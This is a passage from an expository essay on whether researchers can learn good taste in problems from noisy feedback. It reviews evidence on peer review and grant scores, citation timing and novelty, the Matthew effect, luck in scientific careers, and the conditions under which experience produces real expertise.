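Three recent papers extend the evidence to other large machine learning conferences, although over shorter periods. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates the noise in ICLR reviews from 2017 to 2025 by simulating a second committee with a model of how scores turn into decisions, instead of sending papers to two real committees. With three reviewers on each simulated committee, the disagreement rate for 2021 matched the actual rate at NeurIPS that year. If the method holds up, conferences could track the reliability of their labels every year with almost no extra work.

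*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) compares ICLR review scores from the same years with a measure of disruptiveness, roughly how far a paper redirects later work away from what came before. The correlations between scores and disruptiveness were 0.005 or smaller. The 8,586 accepted papers and the 13,716 rejected ones were equally disruptive on average, and 10.3% of the rejected papers reached the top tenth, against 9.5% of the accepted ones. This is weaker evidence against review scores than it may seem, because disruptiveness is a different outcome from citations and reviewers don't set out to reward it. The more recent papers have also had little time to influence later work, so the measure is partly noise, which pushes any correlation towards zero.

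Authors may judge their own work better than reviewers do. In 2023 ICML, another leading conference, asked authors to rank their own submissions. These rankings predicted which papers would be well cited over the next 16 months better than review scores or final decisions did, according to *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025). Among papers with similar review scores, those their authors ranked high gathered more citations than those ranked low, and the gap widened as review scores rose. Of the 22 submissions that passed 150 citations, 14 had the best initial review score among their author's submissions, but 6 had the worst.

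The doctoral student with the paper on arithmetic mistakes could use her private ranking of her own projects as a label, available immediately and with almost no effort, if such rankings turned out to be reasonably accurate. But authors may also promote the paper they like best, and so cause some of the citations they predicted. In the 2021 NeurIPS survey, co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about a third of the time, so the ranking depends on which author gives it. Authors also overestimated their chances of acceptance by a factor of about three. They may know which of their papers is better without knowing how good any of them is, which a researcher needs to know to compare her direction with someone else's.

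### Grant scores

Grant reviewers have a harder job because they judge a plan before there are any results. They also judge something closer to research taste, since a proposal is largely an argument that a problem deserves years of work. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gives each application a percentile rank, where 0 is best, and mostly funds applications in that order until the money runs out.

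In an economic analysis of 137,215 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008, reviewers' scores seemed to predict later impact. Among applicants with similar publication records, past grants and institutions, a score one standard deviation worse (about ten points) was associated with 15% fewer citations to the resulting papers. Without these controls, panels might get credit for recognising famous applicants.

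*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalyzed the same data, keeping only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better because the NIH now seldom funds worse ones. Within this group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations ($r^2 = 0.0078$). If one grant was picked from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the more cited grant had the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

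Both analyses can be right. Fang and colleagues found that grants averaged 9.6 more citations for each percentile point of better score, so a ten-point advantage corresponded to 96 more. But among grants with the same score, the standard deviation was about 600 citations. By the standard used earlier for project success rates, a funder would need about 620 grants at each of two scores ten points apart to detect the difference. The NIH has enough grants to see that its reviewers' scores have some predictive value, but a reviewer who reads a few dozen proposals a year could spend a whole career without seeing enough outcomes to learn whether their own scores were any good.

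Restriction of range explains only part of the weak correlation here. Scores in the restricted set have a standard deviation of about 5.6 points, against 10.2 in the full set of funded grants. Correcting for this raises the correlation from 0.09 to 0.16, so the scores still explain only about 2.5% of the variation.

Scores for all applications, including those the NIH turned down, range from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of about 29. Extending the straight line over that whole range would give a correlation of 0.42, which is too high. At a loss of 9.6 citations per point, the average grant would reach zero citations by about the 45th percentile, so the line must flatten out. Nobody can observe the true correlation, because the NIH sees results only from the applications it funded. This is selective feedback, in which a learner sees outcomes only for the options tried.

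Trends over time could also have inflated the correlation. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while the NIH became more selective, so recent grants tend to have both better scores and more citations. The original analysis guarded against this by comparing grants from the same panel and year. Budget cuts could have inflated the correlation too, because grants funded despite poor scores often had their budgets cut, which may have reduced what they produced.

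Both analyses found the clearest signal at the very top of the scale. In the reworked data, grants with scores of 2 or better received significantly more citations than the rest. In the original analysis, a grant scored near 0 produced about 0.05 more papers in the most cited 0.1% than one scored near 10, about as many as an average grant produces. This is nearly the reverse of the pattern at NeurIPS, where scores failed to rank the best papers. NIH panels may be better at ranking the best work, but the NIH data are also hundreds of times larger, and an advantage of one exceptional paper for every 20 grants would be too small to detect among 414 conference papers.

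### Readership, downloads and press coverage

Readers may download a paper, save it in reference software or post about it within weeks, and a newspaper may cover it, long before those readers cite it in papers of their own. *Enhancing the prediction of publications' long-term impact using early citations* (2025) adds readership and non-scientific factors to early citations as predictors. The case for using attention counts is strongest in the first months, when there are no citations yet. After two or three years, they are useful only if they add information that the citations lack.

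Among measures of attention, readership probably best predicts later impact, because a researcher who saves a paper may be planning to cite it. Press coverage is harder to interpret because it can bring a paper readers who later cite it, raising its citation count without the paper being any better. A learner that used news stories as labels would partly learn journalists' preferences.

### Novel papers start slowly

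Early indicators also tend to undervalue novel papers. In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) scored papers from 2001 across all disciplines by whether their reference lists combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, giving more weight to pairs of journals from distant areas. Of the 1,056,936 papers covered in their summary for the economics site VoxEU, only 11% made any new combination, and just over half of those made only one. In the summary, they call papers in the top 1% of their field on this measure "highly novel".

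The researchers then counted citations over windows of 1 to 14 years and checked which papers were in the top 1% of their field by citations. Over the full 14 years, the odds of reaching the top 1% were 40% higher for a highly novel paper than for a comparable paper with no new combinations. With windows shorter than three years, the highly novel papers were less likely to be among the most cited. Their advantage appeared in the fourth year and kept growing. Moderately novel papers lagged for up to five years and pulled ahead only after about nine.

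Two-year citation counts therefore rank highly novel papers below comparable ones when they should rank them above, and other early signals are biased the same way. Highly novel papers appeared in journals with impact factors 18% lower than those in which comparable papers appeared, so a learner using the journal as a label would also undervalue them. Their extra citations came only from other fields, which suggests that reviewers from their own field may undervalue them too.

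If about 1% of ordinary papers become top-1% hits, 40% higher odds mean that about 1.4% of highly novel papers do, so a researcher would need to write about 70 highly novel papers to expect one hit. Novelty is therefore a poor predictor of any single paper's success, even though it raises the odds. The measure is also crude because it scores papers by how unusual their reference lists are, so it would miss a startling theorem whose author cited the usual journals.

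### Typical papers and unusual ones

Besides novel papers, early counts misjudge the papers that are cited most in the long run. For most other papers, early and long-term citations go together, as Wang, Song and Barabási noted. A learner with early labels can therefore predict fairly well which papers will soon be forgotten and roughly how much ordinary ones will eventually be cited.

The slowest group in Reia and Fontanari's sample, 374 papers or 8% of the total, received on average only 7% of its 50-year citations in the first two years. About 60% of these papers finished among the most cited tenth of the sample, making up nearly half of that tenth. Even the best model, given ten years of citations, missed the slowest group's 50-year totals by about 40% on average.

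After two years, their citation counts were similar to the other groups'. By year ten they had the highest median of the four groups, although most of their citations were still to come. Two-year labels could not have identified them, and ten-year labels would have shown that they were ahead but not by how much.

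## How luck and accumulated advantage blur the outcome

Even if a learner could wait fifty years and see every paper's final citation count, two papers of equal merit would still have different totals. The gap starts by chance, because an influential reader may come across only one of the two. Cumulative advantage then widens it, since early success brings attention and money as well as citations. Waiting longer removes neither effect and gives cumulative advantage more time to widen the gap.

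### The same songs in eight worlds

Nobody can rerun the last decade to check whether the same papers would be the most cited. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) found a way to rerun the competition for popularity several times with pop songs, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 visitors, most of whom came from a site popular with teenagers. Visitors could listen to a song, rate it and download it.

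The experimenters randomly assigned a fifth of the visitors to an independent group, who saw only the names of the songs and bands. They divided the rest among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where visitors also saw how many times earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. Every count began at zero. Because the independent visitors could not copy one another, the experimenters used a song's share of that group's downloads as the measure of its quality.

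The first run of the experiment had 7,149 participants and showed the songs in random order. In the second run, with 7,192 participants, the worlds listed the most downloaded songs at the top, which made popularity much harder to ignore.

Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, in both runs. The hits also varied from world to world. Both effects were stronger when the songs appeared in order of popularity. Good songs seldom flopped and bad ones seldom became big hits, but within those limits a song could finish almost anywhere.

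Some of this variation would occur even if visitors ignored the counts, since each world produced only about 20 downloads per song. To allow for this, Salganik and colleagues split the independent group into random halves, each about the size of a world, and repeated the split 1,000 times. Songs' market shares differed more between worlds than between halves. The extra unpredictability therefore came from visitors influencing one another. Knowing more about the songs or the visitors would not remove it.

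Someone who studied the charts of a single world would be misled. Visitors who can see the counts agree with one another more, so the hits look like obvious choices afterwards. Even a careful student might work out what the top ten songs had in common without realizing that some of those similarities were an accident of who arrived early.

Scientists choosing what to cite know more about the subject than teenagers choosing free songs, which probably limits the effect. But the Music Lab's download counts were a weak form of influence. Salganik and colleagues expected marketing, critics and media attention to have a much stronger influence in real cultural markets, and science has its own versions of all three. A literature search that lists the most cited papers first works much like the later run. Science also has no independent group, so nobody can see how many citations a paper would have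 received if each reader had judged it independently.

### The Matthew effect

In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert Merton argued that eminent scientists get more credit for a contribution than unknown scientists get for an equally good one. He named the effect after a verse in Matthew's Gospel that promises more to those who already have. Eminence also attracts money, good students and equipment, which can make the next piece of work better.

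Extra credit and extra resources distort a learner's labels in different ways. Extra credit inflates the citations of a paper that is no better than its rivals. Extra resources produce a better paper, but the learner may attribute the improvement to the choice of problem. Merton also thought that recognition gives scientists the self-assurance to pursue risky but important problems. If he was right, eminence affects both what people choose to study and how well that work does, so it confounds the relationship between the two.

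He illustrated how arbitrary eminence can be with the French Academy, which has only 40 seats. The person who would have taken a 41st seat may be as talented as the person in the 40th but gets none of the honour. To measure the effect of the honour itself, a researcher needs to compare people on either side of such a cutoff.

In *Matthew*, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012) studied 424 life scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large non-profit funder in the United States, appointed as investigators between 1984 and 2003. The appointment brings both prestige and a big research budget. To separate the effects of the two, the economists looked at papers that the scientists had published before their appointment. Later money cannot improve a paper already in print, so any jump in its citations must come from how readers regard the author.

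They tried to pair each of these papers with one by a scientist who had won an early-career prize. The two papers had to come from the same journal and year, have about the same number of authors, have the scientist in the same position in the author list, and have nearly the same citation history up to the appointment. The economists found matches for 3,636 of the 7,469 papers.

Across all the pairs, the appointment raised citations only slightly. Papers published at least two years before it showed no clear gain. Papers from the year just before it received 24 more citations over the next ten years than their partners, which averaged 68. This is enough to lift a paper from the 72nd percentile to the 81st.

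Without this design, the estimate would have been misleading. When the economists compared papers written after the appointment, matching scientists by their record but not matching papers by journal, the investigators had a 12% lead in citations. Pairing papers from the same journal removed more than a third of that lead. The Scientist reported 12% as the gain for papers published just before the appointment, but the 2012 working paper gives that figure for papers written afterward.

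The prestige effect was about twice as large for papers in less prestigious journals. It was also larger for papers that covered newer topics or drew on distant fields. Azoulay and colleagues think readers rely on an author's reputation when they find the work hard to judge. This is a problem for someone learning taste from citations, because early counts already undervalue novel papers and reputation distorts the counts of those papers most.

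The figure of 24 could be too high. A paper only a year old has hardly any citation history, so the matching is weakest where the gain appears. The selection committee may also have appointed people because it saw merit in those recent papers that citations did not yet reflect. Elite scientists, the group from which the Institute draws its committee, did not account for the extra citations, so it is unlikely that committee members were simply citing their own picks, but they may still have judged the papers well.

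However, the estimate probably understates the total effect of fame, because the comparison papers were also by prize winners. The study measures what one more honour adds to an already distinguished career, and the gap between an unknown doctoral student and a famous laboratory is much wider.

### Just above and just below the funding line

Grant programmes allow a cleaner comparison because many, including the NIH's, fund applicants in order of score down to a cut-off. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off have almost the same score, so which of them gets a grant is close to random. Comparing them later shows the effect of winning, at least for people near the cut-off. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design.

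*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared applicants who narrowly won and narrowly lost grants from a Dutch programme that gives recent PhDs €250,000. Of the narrow winners, 26% later won a mid-career grant from the same programme, against 10% of the narrow losers. After eight years the narrow winners had collected about €180,000 more in grants, not counting the original award. They were also more likely to be full professors by 2018 (28% against 19%).

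Part of the gap arose because only 40% of the losers applied for the mid-career grant, compared with 59% of the winners. Dividing the share who won the grant by the share who applied gives a success rate of 25% for losers and 44% for winners. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their own success rate, about 15% of them would have won a grant instead of 10%. So discouragement explains perhaps a third of the gap. The rest could come from committees rewarding the earlier win, or from winners having the time and money to write better proposals, and the study's design cannot separate these explanations.

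The early grant had no visible effect on research output. Publications, citations and the h-index (the largest number $h$ such that a researcher has $h$ papers with at least $h$ citations each) rose smoothly with the applicants' scores, with no jump at the funding line either before or after the decision. Citations were therefore a better label for the applicants' early ideas here than later funding, which largely reflected which side of the line they fell on.

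In many countries, grant money is concentrated among a small share of researchers. In the United States, the top 1% of researchers receive about 10% of NIH project grant money, according to *Individual Research Behaviors and Research Funding Acquisition Across Fields and Career Periods*. Such figures don't show how much of the concentration is unearned. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, some of it should follow from real differences between researchers, but the feedback loop exaggerates those differences. Bol and colleagues estimate that the gap in later funding between applicants just above and just below the funding line is 40% of the gap between the best-ranked and worst-ranked applicants.

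Narrowly missing a grant can also help, or seem to help, a scientist's later career. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) followed junior scientists who applied between 1990 and 2005 for the NIH's main research grant, which averaged $1.3 million over five years. It compared 561 narrow winners with 623 narrow losers and found no difference between the groups beforehand on any of eleven measures, including past papers and citations.

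In the next five years, 16.1% of the narrow losers' papers were hits, meaning in the top 5% by citations for their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. The losers also had about $0.29 million less NIH funding per person. Regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones, cannot explain the difference, because the two groups started at the same level.

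However, the comparison includes only people who stayed in the NIH system, and a narrow loss raised the chance of leaving it for good by about 12.6 percentage points. If the less able or less determined losers left, those who remained would look better even if they had learned nothing from failing. To test this, Wang and colleagues removed the narrow winners with the fewest hits and the most papers until the same share of each group remained. The losers who stayed were still ahead. Selection alone probably doesn't explain the result, though the estimated causal effect of a near miss on the chance of a hit was only just statistically significant ($p = 0.041$).

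The losers' advantage also looks smaller if everyone who applied is counted. The losers who stayed published about as many papers each as the winners. If nearly all the winners stayed, and the losers who left published nothing, the losers' lead falls from 21% per paper to about 6% per original applicant.

A narrow rejection gives a scientist almost no information about whether her idea was good, since the applicants just above the cutoff were no better. Yet it may push her out of the field or make her try harder. She may then take her later failure or success as evidence about the rejected idea, when it partly reflects how she responded to the rejection.

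### How much of a paper's impact belongs to its author

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, tried to separate luck from lasting differences between scientists. Their main sample was 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years. They measured a paper's impact by its citations after ten years and modelled it as a product,

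$$c_{i\alpha} = Q_i \, p_\alpha,$$

where $Q_i$ belongs to scientist $i$ and stays the same throughout a career, and $p_\alpha$ is a fresh random draw for each paper $\alpha$. Every scientist draws $p$ from the same distribution. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the variances add. The fitted variance was 0.93 for $\log p$ and 0.21 for $\log Q$, and the two were uncorrelated. The stable factor therefore accounts for

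$$\frac{0.21}{0.21 + 0.93} \approx 18\%$$

of the variation in the logged impact of single papers.

A scientist whose $Q$ is one standard deviation above average gets about 1.6 times the citations of an average scientist for the same draw. A draw one standard deviation above average multiplies citations by 2.6. If these two scientists each publish one paper, the paper by the scientist with the higher $Q$ gets more citations only about 63% of the time.

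Sinatra and colleagues also tested a simpler model in which all papers, whoever writes them, come from a single pool. The model predicted that scientists with equally long publication lists would have similar records, but the real records varied greatly, so luck does not explain careers even though it dominates single papers. High $Q$ also predicted Nobel Prizes better than total citations or the number of papers did.

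Sinatra and colleagues found that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. The physicist Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, while the chemist John Fenn won his for work he published late in his career, after Yale had forced him to retire. Most scientists publish their best paper in the first 20 years, but randomly shuffling citations among each scientist's papers reproduced this pattern. It arises because scientists publish more papers in some years than in others, and each paper has the same chance of being their most cited.

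If physicists got better at choosing problems, their later papers should do better on average. These physicists' later papers did not, once the number of papers was taken into account. For 95% of the 823 scientists with at least 50 papers, the $Q$ estimated from the first half of their papers matched the $Q$ from the second half to within chance. That fits the argument that research gives people too little usable feedback to learn taste from. But these scientists may have done most of their learning before their careers began, or a loss of time or energy may have cancelled out a gain in taste. The sample also excludes scientists who left after a few papers.

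### Disputes over the model

The model's description of how scientists work is more doubtful than its arithmetic. It assumes that each scientist picks projects at random and then improves each one by a factor of $Q$, which would leave no room for taste in choosing problems. But nobody observes $p$ and $Q$ separately. A physicist who always picks promising problems and one who picks at random but executes superbly would both have a high $Q$. Luck in this model is whatever does not carry over to the same author's other papers, including a single inspired choice of problem.

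A high $Q$ does not necessarily reflect skill, either. Sinatra and colleagues say they do not know how much it depends on a scientist's education, institution, gender or field, and that the mathematics would be the same if it reflected other factors entirely. In the earlier notation for project outcomes, $Q$ combines the quality of choices, $q$, with the boost from fame, $b$.

Researchers have also questioned whether the draws are independent. In 2018 Lu Liu and others, Sinatra among them, reported that a scientist's best papers tend to come close together, in "hot streaks" that can start at any point in a career. A constant $Q$ with independent draws would not produce such streaks, though the single best paper can still fall at random if the streaks do. In the 2016 data, about a quarter of the physicists' records already varied slightly more than the model allowed.

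### How many papers it takes to average out luck

Suppose that the reliability of a single paper's outcome is 20%, close to the 18% from the physicists. Set the total variance to 1, so that quality contributes 0.2 and luck 0.8. Averaging $n$ papers leaves the quality part alone and divides the luck part by $n$, so the reliability of the average is

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8/n} = \frac{0.2n}{1 + 0.2(n-1)}.$$

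This reaches 0.5 at four papers, 0.71 at ten, 0.8 at 16 and 0.9 at 36.

Sixteen papers is far fewer than the 137 projects it took earlier to tell a 30% success rate from a 20% one, because a citation count carries more information than a pass or a fail and because a reliability of 0.8 is a looser standard. At that reliability, the typical error in a scientist's average is half as large as the typical difference in quality between scientists, so the average will separate the strong from the weak but often misplace people near the middle. Sinatra and colleagues report that the error in an estimate of $Q$ falls below 10% after 20 papers. Their fitted variances imply something nearer 20%, so they may define the error differently.

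The doctoral student studying arithmetic mistakes wants to know which of her directions are good, and she can't learn that from an overall score. If she spreads 16 papers evenly over four directions, the reliability for each direction is only 0.5, even if directions differ in quality as much as scientists do. The formula also assumes that luck is independent across papers. Papers in one direction often share luck, as when a new instrument makes an old line of work useful, and shared luck does not average out within the direction. Hot streaks cause the same problem over a career.

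### Copying last decade's winners

When success depends partly on chance, the winners have usually been lucky as well as good. Their luck doesn't carry over to the next attempt, so their next results tend to fall back towards the average. This is a problem for learning taste by doing more of what succeeded over the last ten years.

In the physicists' fitted model, the median paper receives about 6 citations in ten years, and a paper three standard deviations above average on the logarithmic scale receives about 156. A learner who knows nothing else about the highly cited paper's author should predict a median of about 11 or 12 citations for the author's next paper. That is nearly twice the usual figure, so the author probably was better than average, but it is less than a tenth of what the highly cited paper received.

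Suppose that, as with authors, a direction's quality explains 20% of the variation in impact. The learner copies the direction of the famous paper, publishes something that gets 11 citations, and concludes that she did it badly or that the direction is exhausted. Both conclusions may be wrong. It is just as easy to make the reverse error and credit a change in approach for an improvement that would have happened anyway, since a direction that failed once through bad luck will tend to look better the next time somebody tries it.

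If she knows the reliability, she can correct for luck by multiplying the winner's lead over the average by it. With a reliability of 0.2, a single paper three standard deviations above average gives an estimated lead of 0.6 standard deviations. Sixteen papers in the same direction that average one standard deviation above give 0.8, provided their luck was independent, because averaging them raises the reliability to 0.8. A run of solid results is therefore better evidence for a direction than one spectacular paper.

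### Why more labels remove luck but not fame

People who think taste can be learned from the published record can reasonably reply that luck is a problem of small samples. One researcher may finish only 16 papers in five years, but the record contains millions, and a learner who pools them can average out the luck of single projects. Matching papers by field and year also removes many differences in citation habits.

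Averaging over more papers does not remove the effect of fame. Suppose that quality accounts for 0.2 of the variance in a paper's outcome, fame for 0.1 and luck for the remaining 0.7, and that fame is unrelated to quality. Averaging over more papers then gives the following.

| Papers averaged | Apparent reliability | Share that reflects quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
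| 16 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.67 |

A learner would normally check reliability by correlating two averages for the same scientist, each taken over a separate set of the same number of papers. Fame raises this apparent reliability because it boosts both averages. The confounded record therefore looks more trustworthy than an unconfounded one, for which 16 papers gave a reliability of 0.80. Yet a third of what the confounded record measures is fame, however many papers are averaged.

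A learner could subtract the effect of fame if she knew its size. The Howard Hughes comparison suggests that the effect ranges from almost nothing for papers a few years old to about a third more citations for papers from the year before the appointment. The effect was also larger for novel work, so applying the same correction to every paper would leave the most error in the labels for unusual directions.

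## When experience produces reliable judgement

Noisy feedback doesn't always stop people from learning. Poker players lose many hands to bad luck and still improve with practice, while stockbrokers can work for decades without getting better at picking stocks. Psychologists have tried to explain why experience produces real skill in some occupations and only confidence in others. Their explanations involve more than the speed of feedback.

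### Two conditions for skilled intuition

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, began with opposite attitudes to experts and expected to disagree, but found that they mostly agreed. Gary Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out, and acted on it if it seemed to work. Daniel Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure that he understood each candidate, even after statistics from the training school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing.

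Both accept Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is recognition. Something in a situation reminds the expert of a stored pattern, and the pattern supplies the answer. This can work only under two conditions:

1. The environment has valid cues, meaning stable relationships between things a person could notice and what happens next.
2. The person has an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback.

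Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some of them could tell that a baby had a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and compiled a list of cues, some of them new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Infected babies look different, and the nurses learned from the blood test whether they had been right.

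Stock picking fails the first condition because traders would already have moved a share's price in response to any public information that predicted it. Long-range political forecasting seems to fail it too, since the experts Philip Tetlock followed for 15 years did no better than newspaper readers. More practice would not have helped either group. But cues can be valid without making outcomes certain. In poker, better bets win more often over many hands, so a player can learn to recognise them.

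Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that two groups of researchers disagreed about experts because they had studied different kinds of task. He found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. He found poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists, which Kahneman and Klein reproduce. The good performers tended to have predictable outcomes, plenty of experience, good feedback and material that stayed the same while they judged it.

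Shanteau lists physicists and mathematicians among the experts who judge well, but this may not extend to their choice of research problems. He classed physics as a static domain, which describes solving a physics problem much better than choosing one. A physicist who decides which problem deserves five years of work has to guess what rivals will do, which instruments will appear and what other people will find useful. This is more like the admissions officer's task than the soil judge's.

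Kahneman and Klein use "fractionated expertise" for skill at some of a profession's tasks but not others, and they think it is the rule. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. Financial analysts get ample feedback on short-term judgements but late, sparse and ambiguous feedback on long-term ones, so the confidence they have earned on the first can carry over to the second, where they have no skill. A researcher whose experiments usually work could make the same mistake when choosing a field. Nanda hopes that skill at quick choices carries over to slow ones, but researchers could become more confident in their slow choices without getting better at them.

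### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth introduced the idea of a wicked learning environment in 2001 with a story about a New York physician in the early twentieth century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before other doctors could. The physician believed the tongue revealed the disease, so he felt each patient's tongue before making his forecast. His forecasts were invariably right because he did not wash his hands between patients and was giving them typhoid.

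His feedback was plentiful and always confirmed his theory, but it was worthless because his test caused the outcome it seemed to predict. In a kind environment, feedback is plentiful and accurate, and it shows which judgements deserve credit or blame for outcomes. Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) quotes Hogarth's example of someone well placed to learn, the meteorologist, who knows how weather systems develop and has current data on them.

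Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments*, made the distinction more precise by separating the setting where a person learns from the setting where she applies the lesson. An environment is kind if the information in the two settings matches, apart from random error, and wicked if it differs systematically. Their example is a personnel manager who learns from past employees how test scores relate to job performance, then uses the scores to choose new ones. The table adds a research counterpart to each of the paper's six cases.

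| Learning setting against target setting | Personnel manager | Research counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect match (kind) | The test predicts performance exactly | A program runs or crashes for the same reason every time |
| Match with random error (kind) | The test predicts performance roughly | Good projects succeed more often, but luck matters |
| Learning setting covers only part of the target (wicked) | Nobody hired the low scorers, so their performance is unknown | Nobody ran the rejected projects |
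| Target covers only part of the learning setting (wicked) | The local university lowered its standards, so strong applicants have vanished | The easy problems in an area are gone |
| Partial overlap (wicked) | Hired candidates get excellent mentors, which lifts their performance | Favoured projects get the best students |
| No overlap (wicked) | The manager judges by looks, which have nothing to do with performance | A fashionable title stands in for a good question |

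Under this scheme, luck does not make an environment wicked, though a very noisy kind environment can still give worse predictions than some wicked ones. The luck in citation counts therefore belongs in the second row, and the resources that follow fame belong in the fifth. Hogarth and colleagues did not discuss changing environments in detail, but they suggest that these are usually wicked unless the learner can infer the pattern of change from experience, as people do with the seasons.

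### Judges who never see what they rejected

The third row of the table is selective feedback, which also hides what happens to the grant applications the NIH rejects. Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn wrote about the problem in 1978.

Suppose the head of a laboratory reads 100 proposals and accepts 20, of which 12 succeed. Her 60% success rate alone doesn't show whether she has good taste, because that also depends on how many of the 80 rejected proposals would have succeeded. If 16 would have, the rate among rejects is 20% and she chooses very well. If 48 would have, the rate is 60% and a lottery would have done equally well. Her record is the same in both cases, and she could not distinguish them even with another ten years of such records.

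Now suppose she gives the accepted projects her best students and most of the computing time, and that any proposal, good or bad, has a 40% chance of success with ordinary resources and a 60% chance with hers. She could then choose at random and still see 60% of her projects succeed. Even evidence about the rejects could mislead her. If another laboratory took them on with ordinary resources and 40% worked, the 20-point gap would look like proof of her judgement.

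### The hot stove effect

A learner who avoids an option after a bad experience may never find out that she was wrong about it, even if she could return to it at any time. Mark Twain described a cat that sat on a hot stove lid and never sat on one again, not even a cold one. Denrell and March (2001) named this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*.

Suppose that each project in a new research direction has an equal chance of having a value of +2 or −1, while projects in the safe direction always have a value of 0. The new direction is better because its average value is 0.5. Every learner tries it once and abandons it if the result is −1.

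- Half of the learners get −1 and go back to the safe direction. They believe that the new one pays −1, and since they never try it again, nothing corrects them.
- The other half get +2 and think too highly of the new direction. They keep working on it, and their average result falls towards the true value of 0.5.

So half of all learners permanently reject the better direction, because excessive pessimism, unlike excessive optimism, does not correct itself. The field's average estimate of that direction's value settles at (0.5 − 1)/2 = −0.25, so a survey would rank it below the safe one even though everyone reports their experience honestly.

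Learners who keep reviewing their record do worse still. Suppose that a learner abandons the direction as soon as her running total falls below zero. Let $p$ be the chance that the total ever drops one point below its present level. Half of the time this happens on the next project. Otherwise the total rises by two and has to fall three points, so

$$p = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}p^3, \qquad p = \frac{\sqrt{5}-1}{2} \approx 0.62.$$

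About 62% of learners eventually give up on the better direction. Half leave after the first project, and the rest of the 62% leave after later runs of bad luck.

The effect can occur even when learners don't quit completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) considers a learner who gathers less evidence about options that start badly. Suppose an option's results average zero with a standard deviation of 1. The learner sees two results, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. Across many such learners, the mean of their final averages is −0.14 instead of zero, and 59% of those averages are negative.

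This happens because later results dilute a good start more than a bad one. Suppose each further result has an expected value of zero. If the first two results average +1, ten further results bring the expected overall average down to 1/6. If they average −1, a single further result brings it up only to −2/3. The bias grows in proportion to the spread of the results, so it should be large in research, where outcomes vary widely. It shrinks towards zero as samples accumulate, but a researcher's career may be too short to collect enough of them.

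Denrell also considers ideal reasoners, who take sample size into account. They are right on average, but most of them still end up below the average belief, because many modest underestimates balance a few larger overestimates. The problem therefore comes from which evidence the learner collects, so software that chooses its own experiments would face it too.

Denrell and March find that adaptive learning is biased against both risky and novel options. The bias against novelty arises partly because first attempts at anything new tend to be clumsy. It is made worse because novel papers are slow to gain recognition. A learner who judges them after two years therefore sees a bad first result more often than she should.

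*Hot Stove Effect*, a summary of this research on Denrell's website, reports that executives who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later held less debt and invested less. In laboratory experiments, people take fewer risks as they gain experience, because they become more likely to have had a bad result. The scientists who left the NIH system after narrowly missing a grant may have reacted similarly, though many perhaps left because they had no money.

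### Which research decisions are kind

Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions exists but develops only under specifiable conditions. It is fairly clear which of a researcher's decisions meet those conditions. The entries below are rough estimates for a field like machine learning.

| Decision | Cues | Feedback | Can she test the rejected option? |
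|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Strong, since code obeys fixed rules | Minutes, hundreds of times a year | Yes, at once |
| Experiment design | Mostly good | Hours or days, dozens of times a year | Usually, by running it again |
| Project choice | Weak and partly social | Months or years, a few times a year | Rarely |
| Agenda choice | Unclear, and they may change with the field | Years or decades, a handful of times in a career | Almost never |

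Debugging is the kindest environment for learning judgement. *Kind and Wicked* (2024), a software engineer's blog post, calls computer science a kind environment because compilers and interpreters point out errors immediately. Someone who fixes two bugs a working day finds out whether a fix worked about 500 times a year, and she can also test the fixes she didn't choose.

Experiment design is nearly as kind a learning environment, with one serious exception. The doctoral student studying arithmetic mistakes will notice a bad control if the results look odd, but she may miss it if it produces the result she hoped for, because nothing prompts her to look again.

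Project choice has weaker cues and fewer verdicts, and its feedback is selective. Agenda choice, or choosing a question to pursue through many projects, is worse in all these respects. A researcher who changes agenda every eight years makes five such choices in a 40-year career. By the time she can judge one of them, the conditions that made it good or bad may no longer hold.

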